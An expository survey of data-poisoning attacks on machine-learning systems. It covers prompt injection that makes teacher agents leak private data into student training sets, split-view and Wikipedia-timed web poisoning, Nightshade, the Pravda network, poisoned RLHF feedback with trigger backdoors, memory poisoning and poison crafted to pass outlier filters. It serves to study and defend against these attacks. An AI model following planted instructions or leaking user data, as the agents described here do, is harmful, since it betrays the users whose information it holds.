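An "agent" can also be a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools or operating websites. Recording people doing such tasks is expensive, so developers often record a strong model, the teacher, doing them instead. They then use the recorded steps to fine-tune a cheaper model, the student.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process by planting instructions in the pages and tools the teacher used. The instructions told the teacher to send private information to an outside server. When the teacher followed them, its action became part of the training data, and the student learned to do the same. They call this a new kind of attack, and it is new for software agents, but the worm of 2006 also poisoned a training set that its author could not access.

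Boisvert and colleagues used two sets of test tasks. The first was the online shop in τ-Bench, which simulates customer service. There, the planted text came from a tool that appeared to keep compliance records. The second was WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and there the planted text was hidden in the page. The table shows how often the student leaked data when the planted text was present, before and after training on the teacher's examples.

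| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Training examples | About 4,000 | About 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Leaks data before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Leaks data after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Completes its task before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 0.60% |
| Completes its task after fine-tuning | 43.77% | 16.27% |

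The student became much better at its tasks, so a developer who looked only at the completion rate would be pleased. In the WebArena experiment, the poisoned examples also had to pass two automatic checks. One language model described the goal the teacher seemed to be pursuing, and another judged whether the recorded steps made sense for that goal.

The comparison in the table may exaggerate the effect of the poison, because the student it compares with the poisoned one had no fine-tuning. The web student without fine-tuning completed almost none of its tasks, so it may sometimes have failed to leak data because it was unable to carry out the planted instruction. Clean training could have improved that ability too. Showing the same planted text to a student trained on clean examples would separate the effect of the poison from the effect of training in general.

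### Guardrails and further training

Boisvert and colleagues tried two guardrail programs that inspect what the agent reads and does while it works. On τ-Bench, the student still leaked data every time with either program. On WebArena, the leak rate was 84.55 per cent with LlamaFirewall and 92.73 per cent with Granite Guardian, which is no better than having no guardrail.

They also used four guardrail models to screen the training data. AprielGuard had the best result, finding 69.3 per cent of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. On τ-Bench, it found only 9.7 per cent of the poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard found 20.8 per cent on τ-Bench but also flagged half of the clean examples, apparently because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard found no poisoned examples in either dataset.

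Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would remain after screening for the attack to work. AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the poisoned web examples. When they put poison directly into the dataset in a separate experiment, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99.1 per cent. The effect of 380 is uncertain, particularly since the trigger was different. The argument is stronger for τ-Bench, where 158 poisoned examples would remain. In the direct experiment, 40 examples had no effect and 80 had almost none, but 100 produced a success rate of 97.13 per cent. Boisvert and colleagues do not report training a student model on the screened data in either case.

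Further training may not remove the behaviour. The researchers took a τ-Bench model trained on data that was 5 per cent poisoned and used reinforcement learning to train it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing each one. Its completion rate rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, and a reward for completing a task would not penalise a leak during it. This model seems to have come from the direct poisoning experiment, so the result may not hold for a model poisoned through its teacher.

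### Prompt injection, poisoning or both

When the teacher model follows the planted text, the attack is indirect prompt injection. The teacher's recorded steps become poisoned training data when the developer trains the student model on them.

The attack on the student is harder to classify, because Boisvert and colleagues reused the planted text as the trigger in their tests. That text is an instruction, and it worked on some students before any poisoning. On τ-Bench, the untrained student leaked data in 17 per cent of cases, which ordinary prompt injection could explain. The rate rose to 100 per cent after fine-tuning, and poisoning might explain that rise. The attack is probably best described as making the student more vulnerable to a particular prompt injection.

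Their general description of the attack also allows for a clearer case of a backdoor in the ordinary sense. The planted text could contain an instruction for the teacher and, separately, a harmless-looking phrase as the trigger. If the student learned to leak data after seeing the phrase alone, the attacker could later leave out the instruction, and a filter for hostile commands would have nothing to detect. The experiments with poison placed directly in the dataset show that students can learn such triggers, but the experiments with planted content did not test whether students learn them that way.

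The attack also depends on how easily the teacher is fooled. If the teacher ignores the planted text and completes its task, the recorded steps might make the student more resistant by showing it how to do the same. An attacker needs the teacher to visit the page, follow the planted instruction and produce a record that passes the developer's checks. If 1 per cent of 100,000 recorded examples included the planted text, the teacher followed it in 40 per cent of those cases and half of the resulting records passed the checks, 200 poisoned examples would reach the student. If the teacher followed it in 4 per cent of cases, the number would be 20.

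## Poisoning web pages that are gathered for training

Boisvert and colleagues' attack on software agents worked only if the teacher model happened to open a page with planted text. Developers who train large models on web data gather billions of pages and pictures, too many for anyone to check, but an attacker still has to get poisoned data into the collection. For several popular datasets, an outsider can find out exactly which pages to change, or when to change them.

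### Lists of addresses

Some web-scale image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption for the picture found there. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads each picture from its address, perhaps years after the maintainers did, and whoever controls the address by then can replace the picture.

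Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The simplest version uses expired domain names. Website owners rent their domain names, and when one stops paying, anybody can take over the name and every address under it. In each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images for no more than about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year compiling it and enough domains had lapsed by then for an attacker to gain control of 0.1 per cent of the images for $1,000.

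To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (Their own server returned only error messages.)

The attacker can't change the captions, so must look for pictures whose captions already suit the purpose. Carlini and colleagues simulated this in their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen images, they picked a word such as "apple", found 1,000 purchasable pictures with that word in the caption, and replaced them all with the chosen image. A CLIP model, a network that matches pictures with text, then gave six of the ten images the false label after training on this data. In a second test they used captions marked as unsafe, and a filter for indecent pictures then blocked nine of ten harmless images.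 For each target image, they replaced 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They found that a domain trader had replaced pictures in one older dataset with advertisements, but nothing they found in LAION-400M looked malicious.

### Copies taken at predictable times

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers complete copies, or snapshots. At the time of a study by Carlini and colleagues, it began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made in those minutes keeps it permanently. The researchers use the term "frontrunning" for an edit timed to exploit this.

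Copying the whole encyclopedia takes nearly a day. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article i from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the snapshot starts. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. The attacker has to edit the article before the program reaches it, but not so early that an editor has time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but used the prediction errors and 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted changes to estimate that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would have entered the English snapshot.

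They present this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, though they concede that limits on editing would probably prevent it. The figure makes more sense as the chance that a single edit would succeed. As such, it is a cautious estimate, because it assumes the least favourable timing for each article. The estimate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3 per cent in one. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, so the copying schedule is easier to predict.

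### What maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. By the 2024 version of their paper, the maintainers of six datasets had done so, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also wrote code that lets the most popular download program check the hashes. But three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

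Users are reluctant to reject pictures that don't match their original hash because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would therefore lose two thirds of the dataset.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the procedure. Neither fix suits Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text for many language models, because no trusted moderator checks pages on the rest of the web.

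### Comments on other people's pages

Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it. An attacker may not need to own the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would reach a language model's training set. The researchers replaced existing comments with their own in a local copy of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the result through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

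| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to get that much poison in. A more realistic target is 250 poisoned documents, the number with which Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor. At a rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to reach it, though most of the failures would be pages without comments, which are easy to skip. But the test comments averaged 37.5 words, far fewer than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 comments might be far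 too few. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that is invisible in a stored copy of a page.

Graf and colleagues found only a weak effect on finished models. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these exchanges made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After both models were trained on clean examples to follow instructions, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. For the largest model, 0.1 per cent of the training data is about 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments. Zhang and colleagues' product biases survived post-training at the same poisoning rate, so the outcome may depend on how the post-training is done.

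### The Pravda network

An attacker who owns many websites can publish poisoned text on them instead of posting it in comment sections. In February 2024 Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed a network of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers, with one of the English-language sites averaging 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably written for language models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

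NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. About a month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and reached a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (three for each claim) | 13 (each put eight times) |
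| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much less on links than on repeated claims. One reason may be that a third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts. Their own audit is small, and they call it preliminary. UTS (2025), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested.

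Alyukov and colleagues blame the Pravda links on "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available. Their audit included prompts about both obscure and widely debunked claims, and all 34 links came from the prompts about obscure ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompts.

That inference is doubtful. Poison generally works best where there is little clean data to outweigh it, so a successful campaign would also show up first on obscure topics. A propagandist can also fill a void on purpose, or create one by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has had reason to cover. The audit is better evidence that people who ask chatbots ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine are unlikely to get an answer from Pravda.

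### Looking up and learning

Neither audit shows that the network has poisoned a model. A chatbot connected to a search engine can fetch a page while it writes its answer, and the page then changes the answer without changing the model's parameters. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. The chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching, because developers rarely train and release a model that quickly.

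Many accounts blur the difference between the data chatbots retrieve and the data they are trained on. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating retrieved data, but also explains the tactic as saturating training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the same audit as a finding about training data. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, now defines LLM grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which fits the evidence better.

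Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the title, this was also a case of retrieval rather than poisoned training data.

The difference affects how the damage can be repaired. Removing a page from the search index stops a chatbot from looking up its false claim, but a model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it after every copy of the page is gone. An auditor could tell which has happened by switching off web search and putting the same questions to two models, one trained with the network's pages and one without, though only a developer can easily run that test. At least one developer has taken the risk to training data seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes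 a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites from the training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions.

### Is propaganda poisoning?

Data poisoning is deliberate, so propaganda written to persuade people doesn't become poisoning merely because a crawler collects it. A model trained on thousands of articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, may absorb their slant, but RT has millions of human visitors and would publish the articles even if no model were trained on them. A developer may want to filter out both propaganda and poisoned text, since a model learns from both in the same way.

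The Pravda network is harder to classify because its aim has to be inferred. Its lack of readers suggests that its articles aren't meant for people. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nothing in NewsGuard's report suggests that Dougan speaks for the network. Viginum also found that the sites use standard techniques for ranking higher in search results, which would help them reach people as well as chatbots. The network may also publish millions of unread articles to impress a sponsor. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

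If the network's owners meant to change what models learn, the articles are an attempt at poisoning, whether or not it worked. This is true even if the owners also hoped people would read the articles.

### Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade, a program that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online, so that a model trained on the pictures learns something false. It targets models that generate images from written prompts, and is meant for use against developers who ignore requests not to collect an artist's work.

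Such a model may learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small share of them show any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pictures, over 92 per cent of concepts appear in fewer than 240,000 captions. Shan and colleagues first tried captioning pictures of cats as dogs, and needed 500 to 1,000 of them to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs. Their Nightshade attack needs fewer poisoned pictures and makes them harder to spot. Like Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, it faintly alters a real picture of a dog until an image generator extracts nearly the same features from it as from a generated picture of a cat. The caption is correct, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

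Shan and colleagues found that about 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in all four models they tested. The effect spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". When they attacked 250 concepts in one model, it could no longer produce meaningful images of anything, so the targeted attacks on single concepts together had the effect of an untargeted attack.

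The figure of 100 may not apply to large models trained from scratch. Shan and colleagues tested four models, three of which were existing ones that they updated with 100,000 new pictures. They trained the fourth from scratch on only a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept. In that model, the number of altered pictures needed to corrupt a concept grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to it, at about 2 per cent. The existing models had originally learned each concept from 986,000 related pictures on average. If the proportion holds at that scale, corrupting one concept in a large model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 altered pictures. Many artists acting together might supply that many, but they would all have to steer the concept towards the same wrong answer. The experiments tested Nightshade in a laboratory and do not show that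 artists' uploads have damaged a commercial model.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain has even less evidence behind it. The project began in January 2026 and asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data, mostly code with deliberate errors. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people who work in AI development conceived it. The anonymous source for The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* worked for a major US technology company. An October 2025 paper on how few malicious documents an attack needs inspired the project.

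That paper is evidently the one by Souly and colleagues. It gives the project little support, because their backdoor did nothing without its trigger, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. To do that, its poison would have to outweigh a great deal of working code on the web.

Gergely Nagy, a sympathiser and programmer who posts as algernon (2026), called the project ineffective. Its instructions are for website owners to store its responses, and he asked how serving one repetitive text to the tens of millions of crawlers that visit his sites each day could poison anything. Developers also routinely remove duplicates from their training data.

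Nagy wrote a rival tool, Iocaine, which feeds crawlers endless generated nonsense. He told Ars Technica, in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that it stopped about 94 per cent of the bot traffic to his site. That drop benefits him but doesn't show any effect on models. Alden (2026) writes in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that the hope is to make scraping unprofitable, which could work even if no model ever learned from the nonsense.

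### Poisoning as protest

Artists who use Nightshade are poisoning data in the technical sense, and security researchers would call that an attack. "Attack" here describes the method and doesn't imply that the artists are in the wrong.

One argument for them is that artists lack other remedies. Shan and colleagues argue that requests not to collect an artist's work are unenforceable and easy for developers to ignore. An artist who alters her own picture and posts it on her own site hasn't broken into anything. A developer who asks permission can get the unaltered picture, so in principle the damage falls only on those who took the work without asking. Website owners also object to the traffic from crawlers, which Alden reports is sometimes heavy enough to amount to an attack on the site.

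The main objection is that the poison can reach developers other than the company it was meant for. Datasets such as LAION's pass from one developer to another, so a university or a small firm may train on altered pictures that somebody else collected. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of harm to the systems that hospitals and banks use, which often learn from narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks. Large AI companies can afford to filter their data. Graf and colleagues expect developers of open datasets and of models for less common languages to be more exposed, though few protesters object to these developers.

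The objection has more force against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. A model that draws a cat instead of a dog annoys its user, who can see the mistake at once. If a model did learn from faulty code, the errors could end up in software used by people who have never heard of the dispute. Nightshade also protects a particular artist's pictures by making them risky to take, whereas a page of broken code from Poison Fountain is useful to its host only as poison. A site owner who only wants the crawlers to leave could block them or, like Nagy, waste their time.

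## Poisoning through the inputs of a deployed model

The operator of a deployed system may store what its users send and train the next version on it, so an attacker can submit poisoned data directly instead of waiting for a crawler to find a web page. When a user clicks "not spam" on a message, for example, the email provider can store the message with its new label and train the next version of the spam filter on it. Operators can also train on users' ratings of a chatbot's answers and clicks on recommended videos.

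Some companies repeat the loop several times a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests changes as programmers type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Throughout the day, the company releases new versions trained on the suggestions that users accept and reject. For another model, Cursor turns user interactions into rewards for reinforcement learning and produces a new version every five hours. A loop this fast lets an attacker see sooner whether an attempt has worked and leaves the operator less time for checks.

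The operator can break the loop by keeping users' inputs out of training, by checking a report before using it as a label, or by holding back a new version that does worse than the old one. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, also advises operators to limit how many training examples each user can contribute.

A hostile input is poisoning only if it changes what a later model learns. A spam message worded to get past the filter is evasion. It is also poisoning if the spammer intended the provider to train on it as legitimate mail and the provider does so.

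Some attacks rely on the operator detecting hostile messages, because developers may use those messages to retrain the safety filter that should have blocked them. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 1 per cent of such a filter's training data could make it reject up to 100 per cent of a chosen kind of harmless query.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the chatbot's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft suspended the account after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

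Users famously corrupted the chatbot Tay, but this may not have been data poisoning. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

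According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive posts of its own. A function that repeats a user's words would explain the parroting without any learning. The posts Tay generated itself are better evidence of learning, but they could also have been replies to hostile text earlier in the same conversation. The incident would be poisoning if messages from some users changed the model that then answered others, and Microsoft's explanation doesn't make clear whether they did.

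### False reports to Gmail

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case because they targeted its training data. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

People without access to the stored data can still flip labels. A spammer who controls many accounts can send spam to them and report it as legitimate, choosing both the message and its label. Malware writers who upload files to a scanning service usually choose the file but not its label.

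Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so his account is close to first-hand. But he describes attempts and doesn't say whether they changed the filter, or by how much.

He also describes people using feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, a group of users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. This was data poisoning if the stores trained a ranking model on the ratings, but only score manipulation if they simply averaged them.

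### Fake accounts in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what people will like from the ratings or clicks of users with similar tastes. An attacker can create fake accounts that give one product top ratings and also rate other products to look like real customers. *PORE* (2023), a paper on defending recommender systems, describes a targeted version of this attack, which promotes chosen items, and an untargeted version, which makes recommendations worse overall.

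Researchers usually measure targeted attacks on recommender systems by their hit ratio. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) defines this as the share of genuine users whose recommendations include the attacker's item.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), adding 5 per cent of fake users to a music dataset increased the hit ratio of randomly chosen items, the share of real users who were recommended them, by about 9.1 times. An item that hardly anyone sees can gain that much and remain obscure. On MovieLens-100K, a collection of film ratings by 943 people, the hit ratio was 0.0034 with 0.5 per cent of fake users and 0.0151 with 5 per cent, so about 47 fake accounts got a film recommended to about 14 real people. An attacker with a product to sell might still find this worthwhile if fake accounts are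 cheap, since the same hit ratio on a service with a million users would mean reaching about 15,000 people.

### How ratings train a chatbot

Developers of chatbots often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The loss for one comparison is

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

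which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score. In the next stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An attacker who deliberately picks the worse answer swaps the two scores in the formula, so training pushes them the wrong way.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people hired to compare answers. The attacker writes harmful requests that end with a secret trigger and always picks the more harmful answer. They simulated this attack by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

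The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer answer the higher score. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 74.4% | 28.2% |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the finished chatbot responded to the trigger only when the rate reached about 5 per cent. In the second stage, when the reward model is used to train the chatbot, the attacker can't choose or label answers. The chatbot has to produce harmful answers to prompts with the trigger before the reward model can reward them, and at low poisoning rates there are few such prompts. An attack limited to one subject, murder, needed only 3 per cent.

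Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5 per cent of the data may be impractical, which seems right for paid annotators. But they assume that developers reuse the attacker's prompts in the second stage and don't check for hostile choices. They also warn that the problem could be worse if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chatbot users.

### Two hundred votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the chatbot to make a false claim, then upvotes the answers that contain it. The researchers simulated these votes and used them to train open models with 7 billion parameters.

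In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 ratings to promote an invented animal. The researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that the animal was real and one that denied it. The model chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. A model choosing at random would pick the false statement 50 per cent of the time, so the weaker attack mainly removed the model's preference for the truth. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed.

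For false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent before poisoning. Clean ratings on other subjects do little to contradict a false headline, just as clean training data do little to contradict the secret triggers that Souly and colleagues tested.

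Rando and Tramèr suggest instead that the poisoning rate matters more. They found that a chatbot's backdoor was weaker after two passes over training data with 3 per cent poisoned examples than after one pass over data with 5 per cent. But training on the same examples twice is different from training on twice as many, and they didn't vary the number of clean comparisons. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Hillel and colleagues.

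The false claims rarely appeared when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, it answered open questions about the animal and the news much as it had before the attack. It took 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, for false claims to appear in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its programs, probably because it could already write both versions and the ratings only had to make it favour one.

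Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. They describe its effects as comparable, but their figure for the two-choice test is only 11 per cent, which suggests that the training method matters a great deal. A company might also reject 200 similar votes from one account, a check these experiments did not include.

### Learning from users every night

In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased its user. A second model selected these attempts based on the user's reactions. The simulated users were sometimes polite about failures, so failed attempts could enter the training data without an attacker.

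In one experiment, the shopping model's score collapsed after the first night in three of five runs, falling from 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, and never recovered. In each of these three runs, the second model had mistaken one to three polite thank-yous for praise, so the shopping model had trained on attempts in which it bought nothing. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. With a stricter reader of reactions, only one run in five collapsed, following a single mistake.

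The collapses were accidents, but an attacker could produce the same feedback by thanking the model for its failures. A few examples did so much damage partly because the model had little else to learn from on its first night. An attacker would gain little from this design because each model learns from only one user. If many users shared a model, one user's false thanks could harm all of them, though the others' feedback might dilute the effect.

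Honest users can also mislead a model when they can't see whether it has completed the task. In 80 per cent of the examples that Kongsilp's model learned from in a simulated customer-service task, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it.

### Conversations, documents and memories

Hostile text can influence a deployed system without training it. The table shows when three common kinds of hostile text become training data.

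| Hostile text | What ends its direct influence | When it becomes training data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in one conversation | The conversation ends | The operator trains on the stored conversation |
| False document in a search index | Someone removes the document | A developer trains on the document or on answers based on it |
| False entry in an assistant's memory | Someone deletes the entry and any notes based on it | A developer trains on the entry or on conversations it has influenced |

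An assistant's memory is the hardest of the three to classify. It consists of notes that the assistant saves and rereads in later conversations, so a false entry can last for months. Researchers often call planting such entries memory poisoning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that receive feedback after each task and improve by storing lessons from it, without changing the model's parameters. Someone who gave them false feedback could teach them a false lesson. Memory poisoning resembles data poisoning in its purpose and persistence, but no model has trained on the false entry, and an operator who finds it can delete it without retraining the model.

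Deleting poisoned records may not undo an attack. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) cites SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns poisoned experiences into reusable instructions that still work after someone deletes the original records. The operator would also have to find everything the agent had derived from those records.

Some systems do train during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) considers a chatbot with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the system updates after each message from the user. If φ is the adapter, q the user's message and U the update rule, then after turn t

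φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ)

The user's messages are the only training data, so a user can steer the adapter by choosing what to write. The system discards the adapter when the session ends, so the effect lasts no longer than that of an ordinary prompt injection. Steering the adapter this way is still data poisoning, because each message changes the parameters that produce the next answer. The attacker can't affect other users this way, but could try to weaken the chatbot's safeguards for the rest of the session.

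## Filtering data and limiting the effect of poison

Developers who train on web pages or users' messages have to accept some data from strangers. Defences against poison in such data rely on different assumptions. Filters rely on poison looking unusual or lowering accuracy, and searches that start from verified examples rely on it resembling poison already found. Differential privacy and voting among separately trained models require only that the attacker controls few records. Provenance checks require that the data were sound when first recorded.

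### Removing what looks odd

The invented detector's four harmless training files have a mean score of 2. Adding one file with a score of 10, labelled harmless, raised the threshold from 5 to 5.8. The added file is easy to spot because its score is so far from the others, and an outlier filter that discards any file more than 3 points from the mean of its class would remove it.

An attacker who knows about the filter can instead contribute a file with a score of 5, also labelled harmless. The harmless mean rises to 2.6, and the filter keeps the new file because it is only 2.4 points from that mean. The threshold rises to 5.3, which lets through the attacker's malicious file with a score of 5.1.

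Another kind of filter drops an example if training with it gives lower accuracy on other data than training without it. Nelson and colleagues used this test, called RONI ("reject on negative impact"), against spam containing a dictionary. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, point out that RONI assumes poison necessarily hurts accuracy. The test would keep both poisoned files in the invented example, because the detector still classifies all eight original files correctly with a threshold of 5.3 or 5.8.

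RONI is therefore a poor defence against targeted attacks. It also tests examples one at a time, so it can miss poison that is harmful only when many examples act together. Training twice for every candidate example is feasible for a small spam filter, but not for a language model with every document in its training set to test.

### Poison built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five outlier filters against an attacker who prepares for them. The filters removed examples that

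- were far from the mean of their class,
- were far from that mean along the line joining the two class means,
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- did not fit the few directions in which most of the data vary, or
- were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, and the attacker added at most 3 per cent of poison, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that resisted it best.

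Their attacks combine two methods. The first places many poisoned examples so close together that they become one another's nearest neighbours, as Lan and colleagues' 100 copies of TikTok did. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poisoned examples, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken an attack on a linear SVM or a logistic regression with two classes. If the filter allows a convex region (one without dents or holes) for each class, two distinct points, repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could.

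Clustering the poisoned points does not get them past the two filters based on class means, because a small share of poison hardly moves a mean. To get past these filters, the attacker works out which region each one allows and searches it for the most harmful points. The file with a score of 5 is a simple example of this.

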